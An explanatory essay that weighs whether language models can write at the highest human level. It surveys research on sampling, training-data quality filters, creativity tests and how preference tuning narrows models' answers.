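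Favouring likely words can make a model repeat itself in long texts, even when the temperature isn't low. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports a test in which ten models had to write texts of a fixed length at temperature 1, using five common rules that discard unlikely tokens. Between 96% and 100% of the texts got stuck in repetition. Six newer models got stuck less often, in 56% to 81% of texts. Forcing a model to keep writing is an unusual test, but a model that helps a novelist does need to write long texts.

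A single choice shows how alternatives are lost. Suppose 40% of writers would end a story about a lighthouse keeper by revealing that he is a ghost. The other 60% are spread evenly over 30 different endings, at 2% each, and many of these are better. At temperature 1, a model that has learned these probabilities picks the ghost 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 93% of the time, and near zero it always does, although most writers would have chosen something else. Moving probability toward the answers that were already most likely is called *sharpening*, and tuning on human ratings can also do it. Sharpening removes blunders in chess, but here it removes the other 30 endings, so a reader who asks for a thousand stories in the hope of finding a great one gets the same ending every time.

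## How much the ordinary text in the training data matters

Sharpening favours whatever is common in the training text, where great novels and papers are rare. The sceptics on LessWrong concluded from this that a model can't learn to write like Tolstoy.

The first half of this scarcity argument is easy to check for models whose developers publish their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the contents of Dolma 3 Mix, the collection of 5.93 trillion tokens behind its Olmo 3 models:

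| Type of text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic documents | 805 | 13.6% |
| Program code | 409 | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 152 | 2.6% |
| Research papers with formulas in their original code | 51 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 | 0.04% |

Other open collections also come mostly from the web. According to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), web pages make up 79.8% of the mix for the model SmolLM3 and 92.6% for Marin, another model.

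Dolma 3 has no category for books. Its web pages probably include some novels, since many old ones are free online, though the developers removed very long pages. Other collections do include books. For example, they make up 8.1% of a small research mix in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026). But most books aren't great literature. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) looked at Books3, a large set of e-books in some earlier training collections. Its most common authors were prolific writers of romance, mysteries and children's books, such as Danielle Steel.

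Nobody seems to have measured how much of the training data is acclaimed literature, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose critics agreed on 10,000 great books with an average length of 100,000 words. At about four tokens for every three words, the books would total 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of a collection the size of Dolma 3. *Moby-Dick* alone would be about one part in 20 million. Olmo 3's developers repeated their best web text up to seven times, but repeating the great books seven times would raise their share to only about 0.16%.

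The sceptics are right that the share is tiny, but the amount isn't, at least by human standards. Someone who reads a book a week for 60 years gets through about 3,000 books, less than a third of that list. People learn much more from each book than current models do, so this comparison doesn't settle anything. Wikipedia is also only 0.04% of Dolma 3, yet few people would conclude that a model can't write an encyclopedia article.

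### The default answer and what a prompt can call up

Ordinary text in the training data sets a model's default answer to a vague prompt. It might also limit what the model can write in response to any prompt, if the model never learns the rarer kinds of writing properly. Only the second effect would support the claim that ordinary text keeps models from producing work at the highest human level.

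Scarcity matters less for the first effect than one might expect, because a good predictor infers an author's skill from the prompt, much as it recognised the physicist in the earlier example. Suppose one page in 4,500 comes from a great book, as in the calculation above, and each sentence in a prompt is twice as likely to come from a great author as from an ordinary one. If the sentences count as independent clues, the odds that a great author wrote a prompt of n sentences are

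odds = (1 ÷ 4,500) × 2ⁿ.

After 13 sentences, the odds are nearly two to one in favour of the great author. If great books were ten times rarer, the prompt would need only about three more sentences to reach the same odds. Real sentences aren't independent clues, so a real prompt would need to be longer, but rarity still adds less to its length than you would expect from the raw percentages.

This calculation covers only recognising a great author. The model still has to predict what such an author would write next, and it has relatively few examples to learn from. A user who wants great prose also has to find 13 sentences of it first.

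Research on chess shows that models do learn to estimate skill. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied a model trained only to predict the next character in written records of games. Researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from the model's internal numbers whether a player was rated below 1,550 or above 2,050. The probe did much better on this model than on an untrained copy. The model had learned about skill without seeing any ratings, presumably because strong and weak players make different moves in the same position.

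Chess players also have official ratings, so a program can take the desired skill as an input. Maia-2, a successor to the Maia program that learned from human games, works this way. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), it sorts players into 11 rating bands and predicts a different move for each. Writers have no such ratings, so a prompt for a language model has to convey the desired quality some other way.

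### What happens when a model trains on junk

The most direct evidence on the second effect comes from deliberately training models on poor text. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four small tuned models on Twitter posts. They defined junk in two ways. In the first, junk was short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and the comparison text was long posts with none. In the second, another AI model sorted posts by content, counting clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims as junk. Every model then got the same brief training in following instructions.

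The researchers then varied the share of junk in the training data for one model, Llama 3 8B. These are its scores on a set of difficult school science questions when it wrote out its reasoning. Before this training, it scored 77.2%.

| Share of junk | Short, popular posts as junk | Clickbait and similar posts as junk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
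| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Training only on junk text clearly harmed the models. They often skipped steps in their reasoning and got worse at finding information in long documents. More practice at following instructions and further training on clean text helped, but didn't bring them back to their earlier level. This is some evidence that the junk text did lasting damage rather than just changing the models' default behavior.

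But the mixtures are closer to real pretraining, where good and bad text come together, and their results are much less alarming. When junk was defined by content, the model did no worse on 80% junk than on none. When it was defined as short, popular posts, the model lost about one point at 20% junk. Unlike in pretraining, the junk also came last, after the models had learned everything else. The experiment used about 1.2 million tokens of posts from a single website, and it tested reasoning, memory, safety and personality, not writing. It is still unknown whether training on junk makes a model's stories worse.

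### Filtering the training text

Developers filter web text before training on it. Dolma 3's developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after removing spam, text in other languages, duplicates and similar material. Many developers then score the remaining pages for quality.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method of filtering web text. Developers pick a small set of text that they consider good and a large sample of ordinary web text. Software turns each document into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores every page by how closely it resembles the good set, and the developers keep the highest-scoring pages.

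To build FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages, its developers had a language model rate 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. Dropping everything below 3 removed about 92% of the text, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on this collection.

In two studies, models scored higher on tests when their training text was filtered for quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores 25%. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6%, and it took 300 billion tokens of the next best collection to reach about the same score. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues trained equally large models on equal amounts of text and averaged their scores on nine tests. The average was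 51.6% without a quality filter, 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu filter and 55.1% with a filter from a project called DCLM.

These results show that ordinary text makes training less efficient, not that it limits how good a model can become. On MMLU, a model trained on a less selective collection reached about the same score with eight times as much text. That is a lot of extra training, though, and the best text may run out before a developer can make up the difference with volume.

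Filters also don't work quite as their builders intended. Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained on strictly filtered text usually got better at test questions, but often got worse at predicting the "good" text itself. Some predicted it less well than a model trained without any filter. The reason is in the score, which for an ideal classifier is

score = G ÷ (G + W),

where G is how likely a document is to appear in the good set and W is how likely it is to appear in the ordinary web sample. A document that is typical of the good set gets only a middling score if the web is also full of similar text. An unusual document can score near the top if it looks nothing like ordinary web text. The filter mostly removes noise, as the paper's title suggests. If a developer used a thousand great novels as the good set, the model might learn from cleaner text without getting any better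 at predicting great novels. (The models in this experiment were small, and none of the good sets was a collection of novels.)

### Whether these filters help fiction

Wettig and colleagues sorted web text by format, with one category for short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the cleaned text and product pages 11.5%, while creative writing made up 1.9%. Selection changed that last figure a good deal:

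| How the text was selected | Share of creative writing |
|---|---|
| Cleaned web text, no quality filter | 1.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3% |
| DCLM filter | 5.4% |
| Mix of formats chosen to raise MMLU scores | 0.4% |

One popular filter cut the share of creative writing by about a third, and another nearly tripled it. Choosing the mix for exam scores removed most of the creative writing. That is sensible if exams are the goal, and developers usually choose data by its effect on tests. Olmo 3's developers, for example, gave priority to tests of science, medicine, mathematics and code.

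None of the gains from filtering described above were in writing fiction. The closest of the nine tests is probably HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, but that is very different from writing a good one. The FineWeb-Edu filter lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%, while the DCLM filter raised it to 59.0%.

A filter can also reward style rather than substance. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose under all three educational filters they tried, and between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, went from rejected to accepted. With FineWeb-Edu's filter, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas, including books and literature.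 A filter that favors encyclopedic style isn't much use for choosing text to teach a model to write novels.

Gururangan and colleagues objected more broadly that a quality filter reflects a social idea of whose language is good. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using books, Wikipedia and popular web articles as the good examples, and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher, though each effect was modest. A 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, for example, went with a one-point rise in the score. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained about 14% of the differences between schools.

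The filter's scores also matched other measures of quality poorly. It scored news from reliable and unreliable outlets about equally, and its scores barely correlated (0.12) with examiners' marks on English essays. It scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than Pulitzer-winning nonfiction and novels, and lower than a collection of self-published novels. In the school newspapers' opinion pieces, words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score, so the filter may also penalize first-person novels. The researchers had no access to GPT-3's training data, so they couldn't measure how the filter affected the model.

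More recent filters use different examples of good text. Olmo 3's developers used chatbot conversations and forum answers, and the DCLM filter's examples were mostly conversations with GPT-4. This complicates the tuning claim, because even before anyone tunes it on ratings, a recent base model may have learned from text that a filter picked for resembling a chatbot's answers. Comparing that model before and after tuning could therefore miss part of the influence of people's preferences.

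Could developers filter for literary quality instead? Two projects suggest that it's possible:

- Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, trained a model to rate text on 14 criteria, including creativity and originality. A small language model trained on the text with the best overall ratings beat one trained on 50% more text from a uniform sample. But the overall rating especially favoured science and technology, and the tests again measured general knowledge and following instructions.
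- *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a scorer that learned mainly from creative writing students' edits to AI-written paragraphs. It gave passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, against 4.8 to 6.6 for several language models.

The second scorer looks more promising for fiction. To test this, somebody would still have to pretrain a model on text the scorer selected and have people read the model's stories.

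### Labelling the text instead of removing it

Filtering discards text that the model might still learn from. Developers can instead keep everything and label each piece with its source. The model can then learn from bad text without treating it as an example to imitate, and a user can ask for good text by its label.

Korbak and colleagues had already used this idea in 2023 to steer models away from harmful text, in work on pretraining with human preferences. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied it to ordinary web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each page. For the last 10% they left the names out, so that the model would also work without them. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, the same as a standard model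 trained on 240 billion.

Gao and colleagues then put different website names in front of test questions. On one set of common-sense questions, the model got 54.7% right with no name, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site, www.factmonster.com, and 53.6% with boards.4chan.org, a forum notorious for offensive posts. Made-up names, such as factquizmaster.com, also helped. The model was the same in every case, so its default answers were worse than what it could do. But across the ten tests, with a suitable made-up website name for each and a few worked examples in every prompt, the average score rose by only half a point.

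Labeling training text by quality does not seem to speed up training the way labeling it by source does. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion, but labels with educational quality scores made no noticeable difference. A web address may carry more information than a score, since it groups pages by the same people. The comparison also doesn't show whether a user could later get better writing from the model with a quality label, which is what matters for how good a model's best work can be.

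Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages, where the researchers knew which hidden rules had produced each text. Models trained with labels were worse at working out those rules from a short prompt, but the gap closed as the prompt got longer. A model that is always given a label has less need to infer the source from the text. Labels could therefore make it harder to get a model to write like a great author by prompting it with a few good sentences.

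### Asking for better work with ranked examples

One participant in the LessWrong exchange wanted to prompt a model with a ranked list of works, a method that needs no special labels in the training data. If a model can infer an author's skill from a page, it may also be able to infer how the works at the top of a list differ from those at the bottom.

The nearest test is in *Reward Is Enough* (2025). GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had to write four connected paragraphs, each ending with a different given sentence. The given sentences were unrelated to each other. The same model, with a different prompt, scored each draft from 1 to 10 for coherence. GPT-4.1 then received its earlier drafts with their scores and tried again, for 50 rounds. In some rounds the instructions were to write something different from all the earlier drafts, and in others to write the best answer it could.

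An AI judge compared the final drafts with those from other methods on 100 of these tasks. It preferred the final draft to the best of 50 separate attempts 94% of the time, after a correction for length, and to a draft the model had revised using its own written criticism 86% of the time. Removing the scores made the results worse, so the model wasn't just benefiting from seeing more drafts.

That suggests the model can use a ranking to improve, at least by an AI judge's standards. But the task mostly rewarded coherence, and the model had written every draft on the list, so it had no better work to learn from than its own. GPT-4.1 is also a tuned model, and tuning may have changed how it responds to examples. Nobody seems to have published the kind of test the LessWrong participant had in mind, which would give a base model ranked stories by many human writers, some of them great, and have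 skilled readers judge the story it writes.

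## Whether producing likely text rules out original work

If the way a model chooses words prevents original work, better training text and better prompts won't help much. A model gives high probability to words that fit what came before, but a striking phrase is often one that few readers would have predicted. *Why AI can’t take over creative writing*, an article from the University of British Columbia, calls text produced by choosing words by their probability "plagiarism, one word at a time", comparing each choice to finding a similar passage in the training text and copying its next word.

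David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, concluded from a calculation that a language model's creativity can't exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. He published the result in "'The Cat Sat on the …?' Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity" (*Journal of Creative Behavior*, November 2025). In a 2025 statement from the university, he said that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that "an LLM never will."

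### Where the 0.25 comes from

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the argument. By the standard definition in psychology, a creative product is both novel and effective, meaning that it suits its purpose. Cropley multiplies the two:

creativity = effectiveness × novelty.

He then treats a probable word as an effective one. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" works well, but everybody expects it. "Red wrench" would be a surprise, but it makes no sense there. He assumes that novelty falls by exactly as much as effectiveness rises, so that novelty is 1 minus effectiveness. With E for effectiveness,

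creativity = E × (1 − E) = 0.25 − (E − 0.5)².

A square can't be negative, so the score is at most 0.25, when E is 0.5. A word with a probability of 90% or 10% scores only 0.09.

Cropley places this maximum at the boundary between everyday amateur work and professional work on a scale that psychologists use for human creativity.

The algebra is correct, but nothing in it is specific to language models. Melville would have the same limit if his novelty and effectiveness were tied together in this way. The figure also depends on a linear trade-off, which Dolan notes is a simplification. If novelty were 1 − E² instead, the maximum would be about 0.38. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that a model's probabilities tie novelty and effectiveness together.

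### Probable words and effective words

Suppose 50 words would complete a sentence equally well. A good predictor gives each a probability of about 2%, so by Cropley's rule each has an effectiveness of 0.02, although they all work perfectly. Probability reflects how often people write something, which is only loosely related to how good it is. In the lighthouse story, for instance, the most common ending wasn't the best one.

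The rule gives even stranger results for longer texts. If each word in a 100-word paragraph has a probability of 50%, which is where Cropley's score peaks, the whole paragraph has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, so its effectiveness would be practically zero. The same would be true of any long text, good or bad, so the formula can apply to single words at most.

People's ratings don't support the rule either. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) collected ratings of stories and news summaries written by people and by small language models using various methods of choosing words. The best-rated texts were usually about as probable as a typical random sample from the model, while the worst-rated tended to be much more probable. In machine translation, the most probable output is often no text at all.

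The story raters judged fluency and naturalness, so this is evidence about what sounds human, not what is original. But it does show that people don't always write the expected word. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) found something similar at the level of single words. On average, the words in human text are about as surprising as a model's probabilities imply the next word will be, whereas several popular ways of generating text produce more predictable writing.

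There is some trade-off between novelty and usefulness. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between ratings of originality and usefulness for a set of suggested uses for everyday objects. Cropley's straight line would require a correlation of −1. At −0.49, original ideas are less useful on average, but plenty of ideas can be well above average on both.

### The likeliest text and a typical text

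Cropley also assumes that the model generates text in a standard way, either by always picking the most likely word or by simple sampling. These methods give very different results over a long text, as the example of a biased coin shows.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone flips it 100 times. Heads is the best guess for every flip, so the single likeliest sequence is 100 heads in a row. But there is only one such sequence, and there are a great many with 60 heads:

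| Result | Number of sequences | Chance of each one | Chance of getting any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Exactly 60 heads | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 8% |

Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times. A run of 100 heads is about 11 million times more likely than any particular sequence with 60 heads, but it will almost certainly never happen. About 97% of the time, the number of heads will be between 50 and 70. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar coin to explain why text sampled from a language model almost never matches the model's most likely text.

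A program that always takes the most likely word makes the same choice every time it sees the same context. A program that samples will pick many less likely words, and over a few hundred words it will almost certainly produce a text that nobody has written before. This also weakens the charge of plagiarism, since words "copied" one at a time from hundreds of different passages can form a text that appears in none of them.

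Being new in this sense is easy, since even a shuffled dictionary is new. It matters more that ordinary words can make up an extraordinary whole. Hardly a sentence in Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is strange by itself, but the narrator turns out to be the murderer, which astonished readers in 1926.

Unlike coin flips, the sentences of a detective novel depend on one another. Christie had to make her narrator leave out the right things in chapter after chapter. Random sampling provides variation but no plan, so a model can write such a book only if its early choices change the probabilities it assigns later.

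### How context makes an unusual word likely

A model's probabilities depend on all the text that came before. In a story about a cat that guards a mechanic's red wrench, a good predictor would give "red wrench" a fairly high probability after "The cat sat on the", even though few people have ever written that sentence.

*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) measures novelty in a way that takes this into account. It asks how common a prompt and its answer are together in some body of reference text:

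probability of both = probability of the prompt × probability of the answer given the prompt.

If a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, and the answer has a probability of 50% given that prompt, then the prompt and answer together have a probability of one in two billion. Cropley's formula uses only the 50%.

When a user supplies the strange premise, the credit can fairly go to the user. But the premise can also come from the model's own earlier words or from notes that another model writes for it, since these are context too.

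In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a short note for each prompt, which they added to the prompt of a second model that they left unchanged. The training rewarded notes that led to good, varied answers unlike the second model's usual ones. The notes also worked on four commercial models that weren't part of the training, which gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers with them. Quality, as scored by a reward model, rose slightly. These answers were new compared with what the models usually wrote, which is a much easier standard than being new to the world.

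Albalak and colleagues also offer sceptics a better argument than Cropley's. Learning from past creative successes makes a model more likely to repeat them, and a repeated idea is no longer new. They compared their method with two ways of training a small model directly to give creative answers. In 64 attempts per prompt, the model with notes gave an average of 22.8 answers that were good, novel and different from each other, while the directly trained versions gave 16.4 and 7.6. Repetition is a problem for training, but all three systems answered by choosing probable words, so the results don't support the claim that choosing probable words rules out original work.

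A model that always picks the most likely next word can still produce a surprising result when the prompt asks for one. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 name unrelated words in this way, and it scored higher than 96% of people. This is possible because the most likely response to such a prompt is a list of unrelated words. How much evidence of originality this provides depends on what the test measures.

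### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists use the term *divergent thinking* for coming up with many different ideas in response to an open question. Two short tests of it are popular with AI researchers:

- In the *alternate uses* test, people suggest unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Raters score how original the ideas are, or software measures how far each idea is in meaning from the object.
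- In the *divergent association* test, people list ten words that are as different from each other as possible. Software measures the distance in meaning between each pair of words and averages the results.

Cropley cites studies in which AI stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. Models often do better on these two tests.

Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave the alternate uses test to 256 people and three chatbots, including GPT-4, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle as the objects. Six raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing that some came from AI. The chatbots averaged 2.91 and the people 2.47. Much of the gap came from weak human answers, since some people gave only ordinary or confusing uses and the chatbots almost never did. People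 also had only 30 seconds per object. A later replication, *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, reports that both factors helped people keep up.

*The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) reports a larger advantage for GPT-4 over 151 people. In four such comparisons covered by a review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), models scored between about 0.5 and 2.6 standard deviations above the average person. The highest figure came from Hubert and colleagues, who let GPT-4 produce as many ideas as it could and then cut its list to the length of a person's. Huang and colleagues also warn that the models' training text may have included these old tests and their answers.

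Results for newer models are mixed:

- In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), raters scored ideas from o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models as both more original and more useful than people's ideas, though less feasible. That is hard to square with a strict trade-off between novelty and effectiveness.
- Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the unrelated-words test to 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People averaged 81. The paper's regression implies averages of about 83 for Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, 79 for two Claude models and 77 for five OpenAI models.

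Zhuo and colleagues also found that larger models scored higher, but that the benefit shrank as models grew. Mistral's models scored about 12.5 points more than Qwen models of the same size, a gap of nearly two standard deviations of the human scores. Both families generate text by choosing probable words, so something else must explain the difference.

### Against the top tenth of people

Models do worse against the most creative people. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people on the unrelated-words test. Several models beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people or of the top tenth. At a high temperature, GPT-4 beat 72% of people. If human scores follow a bell curve, matching the average of the top half would require beating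 about 79% of people.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the top tenth consists of people whose one list happened to score well, while a model's figure is the average of 500 lists, including its bad ones. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) made a fairer comparison using individual model answers, and found that only 0.28% reached the level of the human top tenth. If the models had been as good as people, and as varied in quality, about 10% would have.

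Other results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found that leading models matched the average person on a word-association test, though the best person scored 0.850 and the best model 0.825. In *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), raters placed GPT-4's ideas between those of uncreative and highly creative people, but GPT-4 was three years old by then.

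Koivisto and Grassini found that a person had the top-rated answer for three of the four objects. But they compared 256 people with only 33 chatbot sessions, so if people and chatbots had been equally good, a person would still have come top about 89% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the best people were better than the chatbots.

On the whole, models up to mid-2025 seem to fall short of the best human work. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

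### What the short tests leave out

The unrelated-words test doesn't measure effectiveness. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew words at random from a dictionary, and no family of models scored higher than these random lists. They also made a version in which the words had to relate to a given word, such as "unity". Smaller models often did best on it, while more advanced ones chose words that were more relevant but less varied. The researchers suspect training and tuning cause this shift, but didn't test that.

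The test also scores each list separately, so a model loses no points for repeating words across lists. A single list from GPT-4 looks inventive, but Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's lists, and "ocean" in more than 90% of those from GPT-4-turbo, a later version. The most common word in people's lists was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of them.

Doing well on one kind of creative task doesn't guarantee doing well on another. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), the model Kimi K2.5 ranked first in creative problem solving but wasn't in the top five in any other area.

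The human comparison group is also far below the highest human level. The top tenth of 100,000 people is 10,000 people, most of whom have presumably never published a novel or proved a theorem. Each answer in these tests is a word or a short phrase, so the tests don't measure the ability to choose an idea worth developing or to develop it at book length.

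## Why tuning on human ratings favours typical answers

Choosing probable words doesn't rule out original work, but preference tuning changes which words are probable. The mathematics of this training gives a strong reason to expect a tuned model's answers to be more alike, but no reason to expect them to be worse unless raters favour ordinary work.

### Turning comparisons into scores

To turn raters' choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. It gives each answer y a score r(y), called its *reward*, and assumes that

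odds that a rater prefers A to B = exp(r(A) − r(B)),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If two answers have the same reward, raters are equally likely to pick either. With a gap of 1 they pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2 they pick it 88% of the time.

Developers train the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.20. (The natural logarithm, ln, reverses exp.) The gap is the same whether every rater found A very slightly better or 55% loved A and 45% couldn't stand it.

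### What RLHF maximizes

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the tuned model does. (π is just a name here, not the number 3.14.) The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. RLHF then looks for the probabilities that maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the starting model:

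KL divergence = sum over all answers y of π(y) × ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)).

It is zero if the two models agree on everything. The number β sets how heavily the move counts against the reward. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the result as halving β.

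Suppose a sentence could use either of two words, which the starting model finds equally likely, and 55% of raters prefer the first. With β at 0.05 and the second word's reward set to 0, the totals are:

| How often the model uses the first word | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 55% | 0.110 | 0.0003 | 0.110 |
| 98% | 0.197 | 0.030 | 0.167 |
| 100% | 0.201 | 0.035 | 0.166 |

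A model that matched its raters would use the first word 55% of the time. But the reward minus the penalty is highest when a model uses that word about 98% of the time, because the penalty is too small to outweigh the extra reward.

The general solution follows from a short argument. Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. Per unit of probability moved, the average reward changes by r(A) − r(B), and the penalty changes by

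β × [ln(π(A) ÷ π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) ÷ π₀(B))].

At the optimum these two changes must be equal, since otherwise moving a little more probability one way or the other would improve the total. Requiring this for every pair of answers gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 100%. So the ideal tuned model takes each answer's starting probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. DPO has the same optimum.

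### How small preferences become near-certainties

Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels out when we compare two of them:

π(A) ÷ π(B) = (π₀(A) ÷ π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β).

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use this ratio to explain why tuned models lose variety. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.1, tuning with β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, makes the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times more likely. They conclude that a perfectly trained model would often give one kind of answer almost every time. More computing power or better training wouldn't help, because this lack of variety is the correct solution to the problem the developers set.

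Slocum and colleagues express the same result in terms of raters. For two answers that start out equally likely, the ideal model raises the odds of the raters' preference to the power 1 ÷ β. With β at 0.05, that is the 20th power. The table shows how often the model would then give the more popular answer:

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
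| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Whether amplifying the majority's preference is good depends on why the raters disagree. In the comparisons that Slocum and colleagues used for training, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error. When disagreement comes from error, amplifying the majority removes mistakes, just as voting helped the chess models play better than their sources. If people disagree because they have different tastes, the same process removes whatever the minority liked.

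Favouring the majority's choice can also hurt when that choice is usually but not always right. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates. If 40% of the preferred solutions a model learned from used coordinates and 60% used another approach, then with β at 0.1 the model would try coordinates less than 2% of the time.

They also show two stories that a DPO-tuned model wrote when asked for two sentences about a doctor and a close family member. Both are about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. Two examples prove little, but they illustrate the effect. If raters slightly prefer one name or family relationship, or the reward model merely scores it slightly higher, a small β can make the model choose it nearly every time.

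### Rare answers that are just as good

When two answers have equal rewards, exp(0) is 1, so the tuned model keeps the original ratio of their probabilities, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that tuning therefore never makes a rare answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one. This also matters for RLVR, where every correct solution typically gets a reward of 1.

Tuning can still make a rare good answer more frequent. Suppose a model gives a common good answer 15% of the time, a rare good answer 1% of the time and bad answers otherwise. Good answers get a reward of 1, bad ones get 0, and β is 0.1. After ideal tuning, the model gives the common good answer about 94% of the time and the rare one about 6%. The rare answer appears about six times as often as before because the bad answers have almost vanished, but the common one is still 15 times as frequent.

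A rare answer can become more likely than a common one if it gets a higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 1.7%, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of about 0.26%. The rarer answer becomes the more likely of the two when the penalty weight β is below about 0.13. The weak penalty that makes tuned models repetitive therefore also lets them move away from what was common in the training text, as long as other answers earn a higher reward.

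These results all describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output 1 or 2 at random, with equal rewards for both. The optimal solution keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet in all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Unless the model almost never produced a 2 before training, training must have narrowed its answers more than the optimal solution would.

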